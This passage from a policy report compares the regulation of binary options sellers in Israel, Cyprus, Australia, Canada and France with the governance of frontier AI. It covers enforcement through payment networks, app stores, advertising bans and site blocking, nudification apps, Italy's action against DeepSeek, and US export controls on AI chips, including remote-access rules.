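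Other firms stayed and changed what they sold. Jason Roy, who led Canada's task force on binary options, described a family that had lost $180,000 to WMOption and in spring 2017 noticed a new name, PrimeCFDs, on its statements. The Times of Israel's *Canada passes complete binary options ban, urges Israel to follow suit* (2017) reports the case, along with critics' warnings that the narrower Israeli bill would encourage such changes. Two Israelis whom the SEC accused of running the Lbinary website went on to operate call centres selling CFDs. They were still in the industry in 2019, according to Israeli court filings reported in The Times of Israel's *‘Why so little?’ victim asks, as SEC settles $5m. Israel fraud case*. They had settled the SEC's case without admitting wrongdoing.

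Israel closed businesses but did little to punish the people who had run them. The Times of Israel found that by September 2020 Israeli prosecutors had not charged anyone in the industry with fraud, while the United States had indicted about two dozen people. Managers who had lost a company still had the experience and contacts to start another, and no conviction prevented them from doing so.

Later investigations found similar call centres in several countries. *Trail of Broken Lives Leads to Kyiv Call Center*, from the investigative journalism network OCCRP, describes one in Ukraine that belonged to a large investment fraud. *These 81 Investment Platforms Were Part of a Scam Network* (Farran and Lozovsky, 2025) describes another operation with agents in Israel, Cyprus, Bulgaria and Spain. Neither is good evidence of where the binary options staff went, because similar methods do not prove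 that the same people were involved. The second case does suggest that Israel's ban on binary options left room for call centres selling other products.

### Cyprus as the licensing country

The Cyprus Securities and Exchange Commission (CySEC) licensed and supervised binary options firms, including their sales to the rest of the EU, so Cyprus did not have Israel's regulatory gap. IOSCO's remedy was already in place, but how well it protected customers depended on how strictly CySEC used its powers.

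CySEC settled one case against Banc de Binary for €350,000. At the exchange rates of the time, that was less than half of one per cent of the firm's reported 2014 revenue of about $100 million, and less than a twentieth of the $11 million that US authorities obtained from the group in 2016.

The comparison is a little unfair to CySEC, since the revenue figure may include companies outside Cyprus and the settlement covered particular breaches, not the whole business. Legal limits on fines may also have kept the fine low. But a penalty of that size can deter only breaches that earn the firm less than it costs. CySEC's real power was its control of the licence, because a firm that lost it could no longer have sold legally anywhere in the EU.

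Cyprus also gained from the industry, while most of the EU's customers lived elsewhere. CySEC's own study of January to August 2017 found that 87% of binary options accounts lost money, with an average loss of about €480, according to ASIC's *Regulation Impact Statement* (2021). If CySEC had closed these firms, Cyprus would have lost jobs and fees, while the benefit would have gone mainly to people in Germany, Italy or Poland.

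In early 2017 CySEC told Cypriot firms to use only sales staff based in the EU. Finance Magnates' *24option is Latest Broker to Close Israeli Call Center* reports that the broker 24option cited this instruction when it closed its Israeli call centre, and that CySEC was encouraging firms to bring call centres, "and their many jobs", to Cyprus. The instruction suited both customers and CySEC, because it brought salespeople within reach of European inspectors and attracted business from Israel. So some of the firms that left Israel in 2017 were responding to a Cypriot rule as well as to the coming Israeli ban.

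The EU's AI Act avoids part of this problem for frontier AI. The European Commission itself enforces the duties of general-purpose model developers, so a developer cannot get a more lenient regulator by choosing where in the EU to open its office. National authorities still supervise most high-risk systems.

### Australia's warning of April 2019

By 2018 Australia had become a base for selling binary options to the rest of the world. Its five licensed providers handled about 140 million retail transactions that year, up from an estimated 35 million in 2016–17, when there were nine. Their revenue from binary options was A$490 million, very little of it from Australian customers. ASIC's best figure for Australian customers' losses was just over A$7 million for the year to November 2019. That figure left out some providers, but even if the true total was several times higher, most of the revenue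 came from abroad.

The growth coincided with the bans in Europe and Israel, but ASIC did not publish which countries the foreign clients came from, so it is unclear how much of the business had moved from there. Money Management's *ASIC issues retail OTC warning* reports an ASIC commissioner's view that there was a risk of regulatory arbitrage because Australia lacked the restrictions other countries had introduced.

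ASIC responded under existing law. Its *Some AFS licensees may be breaking overseas laws*, published on 11 April 2019, warned holders of Australian financial services licences about selling to retail clients in places such as Europe, Japan, North America and China. Licence holders must provide services "efficiently, honestly and fairly", and ASIC said it would consider whether a firm that broke foreign law was meeting that duty. It told firms to take legal advice, stop any illegal sales immediately, and report them to ASIC and the foreign authorities. It was also worried that firms or their agents were recruiting clients by telling them that an Australian account would avoid the restrictions in their own countries.

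This was close to the rule that Israel had drafted and dropped. ASIC reached it by interpreting a general duty, so the industry had no bill to lobby against. According to Finance Magnates, ASIC wrote to brokers the next day, telling them to stop serving some new overseas clients.

The providers later told ASIC that their retail clients had fallen from over 280,000 to under 12,000, a drop of about 96%. More than 95% of those who remained were Australian residents, so fewer than 600 were foreign. This is good evidence that something drove out foreign clients in particular, because if people had just lost interest in binary options, the Australians would have left too.

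ASIC credits the warning with prompting some providers to stop serving these clients, but several other things happened at about the same time:

- ASIC's power to ban a financial product began on 6 April, five days before the warning, and in August it proposed a ban on binary options. Providers may have started winding down early.
- European countries were making their own bans permanent, and brokers were having trouble getting money out of China.
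- One of the five providers stopped selling binary options, and ASIC does not say how many clients it had.

Normal turnover would also have quickly reduced the number of foreign clients once firms stopped recruiting abroad. At one provider, the median client left after 125 days. If clients everywhere left at that rate, about 13% of foreign clients would have remained after one year and less than 2% after two. The providers could have lost most of their foreign clients, who numbered at least 268,000, without closing any accounts. This is a rough calculation from one firm's figure, but it suggests that stopping new sign-ups mattered more than expelling existing clients.

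The warning probably caused much of the fall, because it explains why foreigners left and Australians stayed. But the text alone should not get the credit, because firms read it knowing that ASIC could take away their licence and had just gained the power to ban the product.

ASIC's figures count only clients of Australian licence holders and do not show where clients who left went. Some may have stopped trading. Finance Magnates reported that two Australian brokers, AxiTrader and IC Markets, offered to move their overseas clients to subsidiaries in St Vincent and the Grenadines and in Seychelles. Clients would be moved automatically unless they filled in a form to object. OANDA Australia told a client in Hong Kong to close all positions and offered no other account. Several other firms obtained legal opinions that they could keep serving clients abroad.

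These were currency and CFD brokers, and there is no evidence that they were among the five binary options providers. If the binary options firms did the same, many clients would have disappeared from ASIC's figures while still betting with the same brand under weaker protection. ASIC could have asked the providers how many accounts they had transferred to companies in the same group. A regulator that issues a similar warning should collect that number from the start.

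### Models sold only abroad or used only in-house

Frontier developers are based mainly in the United States and China. An AI law that covered only models offered to local people could repeat the binary options gap. It could also miss models that a developer uses only for its own work.

| Law | Model sold only abroad | Model used only inside the company |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Covered | Covered |
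| New York's RAISE Act | Covered if the company develops or runs the model at least partly in New York | Covered on the same condition |
| China's 2023 generative AI measures | Not covered | Not covered |

SB 53 has no gap of this kind for a developer based in California. The developer must publish a report when it makes a new frontier model available to others, with no exception for customers abroad. The law's definition of catastrophic risk covers incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, and the victims need not be Californian or American. Large developers must also regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of risks from internal use.

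New York's wording also covers exports. Suppose a company has its researchers in Manhattan, trains a model in an Ohio data centre and sells it only in Asia. It has probably developed the model "in part" in New York, so the RAISE Act would apply from January 2027. If the researchers were in Texas instead, nothing would connect the model to New York.

The American rules are weakest against that Texan company. With no connection to California, it could probably resist that state's law too, and no binding federal law on frontier safety would apply instead. A large developer is unlikely to give up all its customers in California and New York to escape those states' laws, but a company that keeps its best model for internal use gives up much less.

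China's generative AI measures, in force since August 2023, have a gap much like Israel's. Article 2 applies them to services offered to the public within mainland China. It expressly excludes companies and research bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public there. A developer in Hangzhou could therefore sell a model only abroad, or use it only for its own research, and have no duties under these measures. The April 2023 draft lacked this exclusion, so China, like Israel, narrowed its rule before adopting it.

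An amendment to China's Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, commits the state to strengthening AI risk monitoring and safety supervision. It states general policy and does not set out what an exporter has to do. Other Chinese rules, such as those on research ethics reviews, may apply to some of this work.

The measures are less clear about open-weight models. A Chinese company that publishes weights for anyone to download also makes them available to people in China, but publishing a file may not count as offering a service. The measures would more obviously apply to a company that later runs the model for the Chinese public.

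China's government has more power than the measures suggest, as its reversal of Meta's purchase of Manus showed. Officials who wanted to stop a developer from exporting a dangerous model would probably find a legal basis for it. But a foreign regulator cannot rely on that, because the decision would depend on what the government wanted at the time.

### Whether the home government would act

Foreign complaints helped persuade the governments of Israel and Australia to act. Roy told The Times of Israel that the bill came about because several countries had raised their concerns with Israel. ASIC's warning quoted a complaint from the Chinese authorities. Both governments also worried about their reputations, Israel because of the fraud and Australia because firms were using its licences to attract customers abroad.

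Israel could give up binary options fairly easily. Even the trade press estimated that only about 3,000 jobs there were at risk, and the product had no military or scientific value. Lobbying still narrowed the law and delayed the vote. Frontier developers are worth far more to their home countries, and both Washington and Beijing regard AI as a matter of national power. A complaint from Canada or Brazil about an American model is likely to carry less weight than Canada's complaints about binary options did in Israel.

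A dangerous AI model sold only abroad could still harm people in its home country, for example through a cyberattack, whereas the victims of binary options sold only abroad were all foreigners. The home government therefore has a selfish reason to regulate severe risks from models that are exported or used internally. That reason is much weaker for ordinary consumer harm, such as a chatbot giving foreign customers bad financial advice.

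This favours a home-country rule that applies when a company trains a powerful model, as California's does, and takes customers into account only for duties that concern them. Such a rule covers models that are exported or used only inside the company, without requiring legislators to care much about foreigners.

To address consumer harm, a government could copy ASIC and treat a serious breach of the host country's AI law as a breach of the developer's duties at home. ASIC could do this because it could withdraw the firms' licences. California and New York don't license frontier developers, so they would first need to create a duty and a penalty.

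The harder problem is deciding which foreign laws to help enforce. ASIC was willing to back China's restrictions on currency trading, since few Australians would object to them. An American regulator that applied the same principle to AI could end up punishing a developer for breaking Chinese censorship rules. A workable policy would have to list the foreign laws it covers, perhaps those on incident reporting and safety testing, and developers would lobby over which laws to include.

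## Cutting off payments, apps, advertising and websites

When the home country will not act against a seller, the host country has to act through businesses it can reach. A binary options seller might consist of a company in Anguilla and a call centre in Tel Aviv, but its customers paid with cards from local banks, installed apps from Apple or Google, and opened its website through a local internet provider. The seller depended on these intermediaries, and they had addresses, lawyers and reputations, so regulators in Canada, Australia and France asked or ordered them to stop helping the sellers.

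### Card payments

A card payment passes from the seller's bank through a network such as Visa or Mastercard to the customer's bank. The network sets rules for both banks, so it can tell them to refuse a whole class of seller, including sellers that no regulator has found yet.

Canada's securities regulators formed a Binary Options Task Force in 2016, as complaints rose. Manitoba had four complaints in 2015 and more than 58 in 2016, according to the Manitoba Securities Commission (2017). Weinglass reports in *I have yet to come across a single, legitimate binary options boiler* that the national total passed 800 in a year.

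The card networks could act without a new law, under their contracts with banks. *Mastercard Determined to Cut Binary Options Deposits from Canada* (Mizrahi, 2016) reports that Mastercard began to list binary options as damaging to its brand, alongside psychoactive "herbal" drugs and illegal ivory. It had checked that no province had approved any provider, so all of Canada was off limits. Visa had sent banks and processors its own instructions on sellers that targeted Americans and Canadians (Finance Magnates, *Visa Tightens Screws on Binary Options, Targeting US and Canada*).

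Canada's ban followed a year later. Commenters on the draft doubted that fraudsters would obey it, and the Canadian Securities Administrators' *CSA Multilateral Notice of Multilateral Instrument 91-102 Prohibition of Binary Options* (2017) did not really dispute this. One stated aim of the ban was to disrupt the payment processing and advertising that sellers relied on. According to Investment Executive, the regulators later wrote that the ban had "opened a door" to asking legitimate companies to stop doing business with the sellers.

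The task force also signed a referral agreement with Mastercard, under which they exchanged information on the most active illegal firms. In 2017 it joined US authorities in briefing payment processors, app providers and social media companies on how the fraud worked. Several of them then changed their policies, according to IOSCO. Louis Morisset, the regulators' chair, told Wealth Professional (*CSA tackles binary options problem head on*) that getting the technology companies' attention was "not necessarily easy", but that they understood once they realised they were facilitating fraud. An AI regulator complaining about a missing safety report would have a weaker argument.

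Canada's ombudsman for banking and investments, OBSI, confirmed that both networks had blocked binary options payments, but found that Canadians could still buy the options "using other means and through other jurisdictions". OBSI's *Binary options are highly risky and can leave investors with no protection* does not list those means. Wire transfers were an obvious one, since Jason Scharf's customers had used them. A seller could also take payments through a company with a different name, and a bank cannot refuse a seller it does not recognise.

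The networks' cooperation also didn't get much money back. IOSCO had mentioned refunds from card companies as a possible result of the referral agreement. In the cases OBSI investigated, however, the card companies had refused customers' requests for a chargeback, a reversal of the payment. OBSI could not recommend that the banks pay compensation, because they had followed the networks' rules. Nikolova's *Canada's Financial Ombudsman warns binary options present systemic risk as chargebacks fail* reports that OBSI published this nearly a year after regulators announced the ban. A regulator that negotiates with a card network should therefore ask for changes to the refund rules as well as a block.

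### App stores

In March 2017 ASIC searched app stores and found more than 330 binary options apps from apparently unlicensed providers. Companies that issued the options offered 63% of the apps, and another 25% came from sellers of trading signals, which are tips on when to bet. Four in five apps carried no risk warning, and one advertised a profit of up to 620% on a single trade.

*Unravelled pseudo investments and mobile apps* (Soljo and Magat, 2017) describes how ASIC asked Apple and Google to take the apps down. Both did so, and ASIC praised their speed without saying how many days it took. The CFTC and the Canadian task force made a similar approach, using the CFTC's public list of unregistered foreign firms. By June 2017 Apple had stopped accepting binary options apps. That probably mattered more than the removals, because a developer can easily resubmit a deleted app under another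 name.

A seller without an app could still reach phone users through its website. Australia's licensed providers roughly quadrupled their business by 2018, despite Apple's ban. ASIC was not targeting these firms, and most of their clients were abroad, but their growth suggests that a binary options business could manage without an iPhone app.

### Advertising

France's Sapin 2 law of December 2016 banned electronic advertising of binary options and the riskiest currency and CFD contracts. The ban covers emails, banners, apps, social media posts and sponsorship. It does not cover what a firm acting legally publishes on its own website.

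AMAFI, a French association of financial firms, objected that the planned restriction would bind only licensed firms, although unlicensed ones were behind most of the fraud and already risked criminal penalties. The ban addresses this by also covering the advertising industry. A French company that sells advertising space has an office in France, even if the advertiser does not. The consumer protection authority checked 90 businesses in 2017 and issued 14 warnings, 17 injunctions and 8 notices, according to Nikolova in *France's competition watchdog checks 90 entities over FX, binary options ads*.

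Illegal advertisements fell by 70% in 2017 compared with 2016, according to the AMF's *The Joint Unit of the Autorité de Contrôle Prudentiel et de Résolution*. Yet Nikolova reported in *FX, binary options ads still dominate France's investment advertising landscape* that currency trading and binary options still made up 20% of online investment advertising in the first nine months of 2017, more than any other product. Both figures can be right, because some currency products remained legal to advertise. The 70% fall is also in the number of advertisements, and fewer advertisements could still have reached many people.

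The large platforms' policies reached further than French law because they applied in many countries at once. Facebook banned binary options advertisements in January 2018, and Google did the same from June. Canadian regulators had been pressing social media companies for such a ban.

Japan's financial regulator instead asked the internet advertising association to refuse ads from any broker whose registration it could not confirm on an official list. A list of approved firms is easier to maintain than a list of illegal ones, since a seller cannot get round it by changing its name. This approach only works if someone licenses the legitimate firms, and nobody does that for most AI products.

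### Blocking websites

From 2014 the AMF could use a general law on the digital economy to ask a French court to block a site, but the process was complicated until the Sapin 2 law simplified it. The AMF now sends the unlicensed firm a formal notice, with a copy to the internet provider, and each has a week to respond. If the site stays up, the AMF asks the Paris court for an order.

In 2017 the court held five hearings and made 20 orders covering 42 sites or domain names. Another 22 sites closed to the French public before any hearing, so about a third of the closures needed only the notice. By spring 2018 the total since 2014 had reached 138 addresses, according to the AMF's *Forex, binary options*. Subtracting the cases since the start of 2017 leaves 64 for 2014 to 2016, about 21 a year. Under the new procedure, the AMF closed 64 in 2017 alone.

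The AMF worked faster under the simpler law, but it had 445 currency and binary options sites on its blacklists and was finding about one more a week. At 64 closures a year, it did little more than keep up with new sites. Hearings took place about every two months, but a seller could register a new web address in minutes. The AMF watched for blocked sites that reopened, but if a seller came back under a new name and address, it had to repeat the whole procedure.

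### Which tool to use first

No regulator has tested these tools against each other, so the ranking here, from most to least useful, is a judgement based on the cases.

| Tool | Speed | Cost to the regulator | Reach | Ease of replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card blocking | Months to arrange, then automatic | Moderate; needs a steady exchange of information | Any seller that banks can recognise | Hard; wire transfers put customers off, and disguised merchants can be caught |
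| Advertising bans | Slow to adopt, then fairly quick | Moderate; someone has to monitor the advertisements | Wide if a global platform adopts the ban | Moderate; affiliates and cold calls remain |
| App removal | Fast once the store has a list | Low; two companies control most of the market | Phone users, and only where the store acts | Easy; the seller uses a website |
| Site blocking | Weeks for each group of addresses | High; needs notices and court hearings | One country and the listed addresses | Very easy; the seller registers a new address |

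Card blocking comes first because it affects the seller's income directly. A regulator with few staff might still start with the app stores, since a search and two letters take little time. Site blocking is weak alone, but it can affect a seller that takes cryptocurrency and finds its customers by telephone.

### Whether fewer people lost money

The number of apps removed and addresses blocked measures what regulators and intermediaries did, but not whether customers lost less money, because a customer who reaches the same seller by another route loses just as much.

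Complaints are a more direct measure of harm, and in France they fell. The AMF's ombudsman received 172 cases about speculative trading in 2016, 25% fewer than in 2015, according to the AMF's *Point presse pédagogique* (2017). The number fell again in 2017, by about half, which the AMF (2018) attributed partly to its own campaign. The first fall came before the advertising ban, so it must have had another cause. The ombudsman can deal only with licensed firms, and in 2017 passed another 43 cases about illegal firms to the public prosecutor. The drop in cases is therefore weak evidence about the sites that the AMF was blocking.

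In Canada, calls about possible binary options fraud surged after the ban, which the regulators attributed to victims feeling safe enough to come forward. The French regulator took a fall in complaints as a sign of success. Either reading may be correct, but complaint numbers can't show whether a measure worked if both a rise and a fall count as good news. On the day the Canadian ban took effect, Jason Roy warned in the Manitoba Securities Commission's *Major investment fraud derailed, but fraudsters changing tracks* (2017) that sellers were already switching to currency trading, CFDs and cryptocurrencies.

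France has continued to block sites on a larger scale. In 2024 the AMF had 181 fraudulent web addresses shut down, 64 of them without a court decision, according to Finance Magnates' *French AMF shuts down 181 fraud investment sites in 2024*. Victims of investment scams still lost an average of €29,500 that year, and nobody knows what they would have lost without the blocking. IOSCO warned in its *Statement on Concerns Related to Binary Options* (2018) that investors are unlikely to recover their money even when a regulator shuts a seller down.

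### Nudification apps

Nudification apps are the closest AI parallel, because their owners are often anonymous and can set up again quickly. The EU ban has applied only since 2 December 2026, so there is no record of its effects. It may help as the Canadian ban did, because a regulator can now tell an app store that the product is illegal, where previously it might have had to rely on the store's own content policy.

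Lawsuits against the operators have had mixed results. In August 2024 San Francisco's City Attorney sued the people and companies behind 16 nudification websites, which had received more than 200 million visits in six months. By June 2025 ten of the sites had gone offline or stopped serving California, and one company had agreed to pay $100,000. These results also don't show whether overall use of such sites fell, since the visitors may have moved to other sites.

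ClothOff, one of the best-known services, looks a lot like a binary options brand. Its company is registered in the British Virgin Islands. In 2024 The Guardian traced payments for it to a London company that claimed to sell products for architects. Binary options groups similarly used payment companies with unrelated names. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data in October 2025. A teenager in New Jersey sued it the same month, and her lawyers believed its operators were in Belarus. Orders and judgments are hard to enforce against such a company, so victims depend heavily on intermediaries.

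Those intermediaries have been slow and inconsistent. Meta already prohibited advertisements for nudification apps when researchers found thousands of these advertisements on its platforms in early 2025. That June, Meta sued the Hong Kong company behind the CrushAI apps, accusing it of repeatedly evading Meta's advertising checks. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, an American watchdog, found 55 apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's that could undress people in photographs. Apple removed 28 after hearing from the group.

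Nudification apps are harder to find than the binary options apps ASIC reported, because they can look like ordinary photo editors or face-swapping apps, while a binary options app has to advertise what it sells. App store staff would have to test what the software does, and an update could change that the next day.

A company's size also affects how well these measures work. In January 2026 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, was producing sexualised images of real people on the social network X. Three US senators asked Apple and Google to remove the X and Grok apps from their stores, but both companies kept them. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, then lifted the blocks within weeks after X promised safeguards. Site blocking achieved more here than it usually did against binary options, because X had users and a brand in those countries. It could not simply reopen under a new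 name, so it had a reason to negotiate.

### Italy and DeepSeek

A free chatbot from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, rose to the top of app store charts in January 2025. On 28 January the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, asked the company what personal data it collected, on what legal basis, and whether it stored the data in China. By the next day the app had disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores.

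DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The claim was weak, because the EU's data protection law covers foreign companies that offer services, even free ones, to people in the EU. On 30 January the Garante rejected the reply as completely insufficient, ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data and opened an investigation. It addressed the order to DeepSeek's companies in Hangzhou and Beijing, which it could not easily force to obey.

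The app's disappearance came before the order, so it is poor evidence of what the order achieved. It also stopped only new downloads. People who already had the app, or who used the website, could keep using the chatbot at first. Cutting off payments would not have helped, because the chatbot was free.

Another Italian regulator, the competition authority, had more success with DeepSeek. In June 2025 it opened a case against the company for failing to warn users clearly that its chatbot could produce false information. The case suggests that Italians could still use the service. The authority closed it around the end of the year, after DeepSeek, which had earlier denied being subject to Italian law, made binding commitments to improve its warnings.

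South Korea had a quicker result. DeepSeek suspended downloads there in February 2025, on the privacy regulator's recommendation, and resumed them in late April after changing its privacy terms. Similarly, OpenAI made ChatGPT unavailable in Italy in 2023 and restored it about four weeks later with changes that the Garante had demanded. Losing access to a market puts pressure on companies like these, which want to keep their users, but it only inconveniences an anonymous seller that plans to reopen soon.

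### Models that customers never visit

DeepSeek had also published the weights of its main model, and the Italian order did not affect copies of them. Anyone with a suitable computer can download the weights and then run the model without an app, a subscription or a connection to DeepSeek. Blocking the download page would stop only later downloads from that page, and other people can repost the file.

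How much this matters depends on the rule's purpose. The Garante was protecting personal data, so an Italian who ran the model at home and sent nothing to China was no longer a problem. If the rule were meant to keep a dangerous capability from the public, the same download would defeat it. Intermediaries can still act against a business that sells access to a downloaded model, because that business needs customers and a way to charge them.

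A model that a company uses only for its own work has no app store listing, advertisements or public website to block. Its developer still depends on cloud and chip suppliers, so a regulator must either act through them or have some power over the developer itself.

### Safeguards when private companies enforce public rules

Apple removes apps at a regulator's request without a court finding that the developer broke the law. ASIC's list covered providers that "appeared to be unlicensed", which is a reasonable basis for an inquiry but leaves room for mistakes. Apple's later ban on all binary options apps also shut out American exchanges that could sell the contracts legally. Apple is free to choose which apps it offers, but the combined effect was stricter than US law.

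France's procedure is slower because it gives the seller notice and puts a judge in charge. By contrast, Italy's system against pirated sports broadcasts requires internet providers to block reported addresses within 30 minutes, without a court order. In October 2024, it cut off part of Google Drive for several hours.

Canadian courts have tried to set conditions for orders to block websites. In *AMF c. CoinEx* (2025), Québec's financial regulator asked the court to make internet providers block a site, and the court drew on *GoldTV*, an earlier television piracy case. Because blocking orders compel companies that have done nothing wrong to act, the judge in *GoldTV* considered whether the order was necessary, what it would cost the providers, and whether it would obstruct lawful use. That order also had an expiry date.

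An AI rule could include most of this. The regulator would put each request in writing, name the law it relies on and publish the request unless that would harm a victim or an investigation. The developer would get notice and a quick appeal to a court. In an emergency the intermediary could act first, but the block would lapse after a few days unless a judge confirmed it.

These protections matter more for a general chatbot than for a binary options site or a nudification app. Millions of people may use the chatbot to study, write or discuss politics, and a block stops those uses along with the conduct the regulator objects to. Before allowing a block on such a service, a court should ask whether the regulator could require the company to switch off one feature instead.

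## Controlling computing power that is bought or rented abroad

Even a company that uses its best model only in-house has to buy or rent chips, and few companies sell them. Many proposals for regulating AI therefore start with computing power.

### Why governments start with chips

Nvidia designs most of the chips that train frontier models, and one company in Taiwan, TSMC, makes most of the world's advanced processors. The chips are expensive, and a large training run needs thousands of them for weeks or months, in buildings that can use as much electricity as a town. *Beyond Training* explains that a few laboratories ran a few very long computations, so governments wrote rules about those. Chips are also easier to withhold than model weights, which can be copied like any other file.

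The United States can control chips made in Taiwan because its export law covers some foreign products made with American technology. Few other governments have this power. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, administers the controls. For advanced chips, the rule on foreign products once applied only to shipments bound for certain groups of countries, but it now applies worldwide, according to Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025).

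### Two ways round a ban on shipments

A rule against shipping chips to China leaves two gaps. A Chinese company can have a subsidiary in Singapore buy the chips, or it can rent chips that another company owns in Malaysia and use them over the internet. Renting in this way is called remote access, and only data crosses the border.

A buyer in Singapore who secretly sends export-controlled chips on to China is smuggling, which is evasion. Renting out the chips' computing power from a data centre abroad was arbitrage, because it was legal. The US Bureau of Industry and Security issued an opinion in January 2009 that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not an export, and confirmed it in 2014, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Malaysian data centre could therefore rent a Chinese developer chips that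 needed a licence to be shipped to China.

Both methods seem to have been common. The New York Times reported that a company called Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor, Malaysia, according to *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026). In his opening statement in December 2026, Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, cited reports of similar arrangements in Singapore and Thailand. He also mentioned smuggling and the use of intermediaries in third countries (*Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, Hendrix, 2026).

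### Controls on buying

| Date | US measure | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licence to ship advanced chips to China | In force, but eased for some chips in January 2026 |
| November 2023 | Licence to sell them to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the buyer is | In force |
| January 2025 | Licence to ship them almost anywhere (the AI Diffusion Rule) | Never enforced; formally rescinded in November 2026 |
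| September 2025 | Restrictions on listed companies extended to firms they own at least 50% of | Suspended through 10 January 2027 |
| November 2026 | Licence for chips that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies | In force since 19 November |

The first rule depended on where the chips were going. A year later, BIS announced changes to close loopholes in it, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. Since then, an exporter has needed a licence to supply a Chinese group's subsidiary in Singapore, even if the chips never leave Singapore. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* dates this headquarters test to November 2023. The test is harder to escape than one based on destination, because setting up a new subsidiary doesn't change where the parent is. A company that really moves its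 headquarters, as Manus did, is a harder case for the test.

In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration tried to close the third-country gap with the AI Diffusion Rule, which required a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world. The rule also covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, by the law firm Perkins Coie. King & Spalding, another law firm, lists exceptions for 18 allied and partner countries, small orders, and approved data centres that accepted security standards and quotas.

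But the rule also burdened many buyers with no connection to China, and the industry and American allies protested. Companies had 120 days, until mid-May 2025, to start complying. That month the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule.

Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* explains that the AI Diffusion Rule had moved the headquarters test to a different part of the regulations, so companies could argue that dropping the rule had also removed the test. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reported that an 18-month enforcement gap may have let Chinese firms buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips without licences. Trump administration officials disputed that there had been a gap.

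On 31 May 2026 BIS confirmed that the headquarters test was still in force. It also allowed data centres that might have received chips without a licence to keep using them until further notice. A government that abandons a rule should state at once which older duties survive, or it may struggle to undo what companies did in the meantime.

The 50% rule deals with a different list, the Entity List, which names foreign companies and organisations that face extra restrictions on American goods. A listed company could avoid these restrictions by buying through an unlisted subsidiary. In September 2025 BIS extended the restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones. It suspended the change for a year in November, and BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) lengthened the suspension by two months.

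Trade policy was the reason for the extension, which DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) describes as part of the truce between the two countries. China also extended its own suspension of export controls on 16 American entities for the same two months, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026).

The suspension probably matters less for advanced chips than it seems. If a listed Chinese company wholly owns a firm in Singapore, the headquarters test already covers that firm. The 50% rule would mainly extend the controls to other goods and to joint ventures with no single Chinese parent.

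### The rule of 19 November 2026

The new rule narrows the rental gap by controlling the chips inside the data centre. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips if the supplier has "knowledge" that a data centre, wherever it is, will use them to provide a significant amount of computing power to certain companies. These are companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Recommender systems, such as those that online shops and social networks use, are exempt.

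A "significant" amount is more than 12 million units of total processing performance, or TPP. A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H200 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800. The threshold therefore equals about 760 H200s.

That is a small cluster for training. Running at 40% of its top speed, it would take about a year to perform 10²⁵ operations, the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and about ten years to reach California's threshold of 10²⁶. A Chinese developer therefore can't train a new frontier model within the limit at one site. Morrison Foerster notes that the limit also applies across "linked data centers", which share work and data over a network as if they were a single data center.

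Who has to apply depends on when the Chinese customer appears:

- If the supplier knows about the customer before shipping the chips, the supplier needs the licence.
- If the data centre takes on the customer later, its owner or operator needs one, or whoever else transfers the chips, even if that party had no role in the original sale.
- If the data centre was already serving the customer before the rule, it has until 17 February 2027 to get a licence, or it may face restrictions on future exports.

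BIS decides applications case by case. The duties apply to American chips even when a foreign manufacturer has built them into its own servers.

The rule also requires data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories to investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect ownership or control by people or companies in the restricted countries. In US export law, "knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly probable. Officials can infer that awareness from a company's deliberate failure to look, so a provider cannot protect itself by not asking who owns a customer.

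A second part returns to controls by destination. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that chips will be diverted to someone the licence rules were meant to exclude. Companies with an American parent are exempt if the exporter reports the transaction. The Commerce Secretary can add countries, and BIS threatens consequences, including import restrictions, for governments that tolerate evasion. A list of five countries is less disruptive than a worldwide rule, but it gives smugglers a reason to route chips through countries that aren't listed.

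Parts of the rule may change, since companies can comment until 19 January 2027 and Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's statements about the legality of earlier rentals "contestable". The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to the BIS (2026) press release, but a different agency must enforce it. An expert quoted in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) had never seen that happen before. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* had reported that the rule could help the Commerce Department answer its critics.

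### How many chips got through

Individual smuggling cases have mostly been small. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a case over illegal exports and attempted exports of at least $160 million of Nvidia chips. At $30,000 to $35,000 a chip, that is around 5,000 chips, similar to the few thousand that Redwood Research says is common for a smuggled batch.

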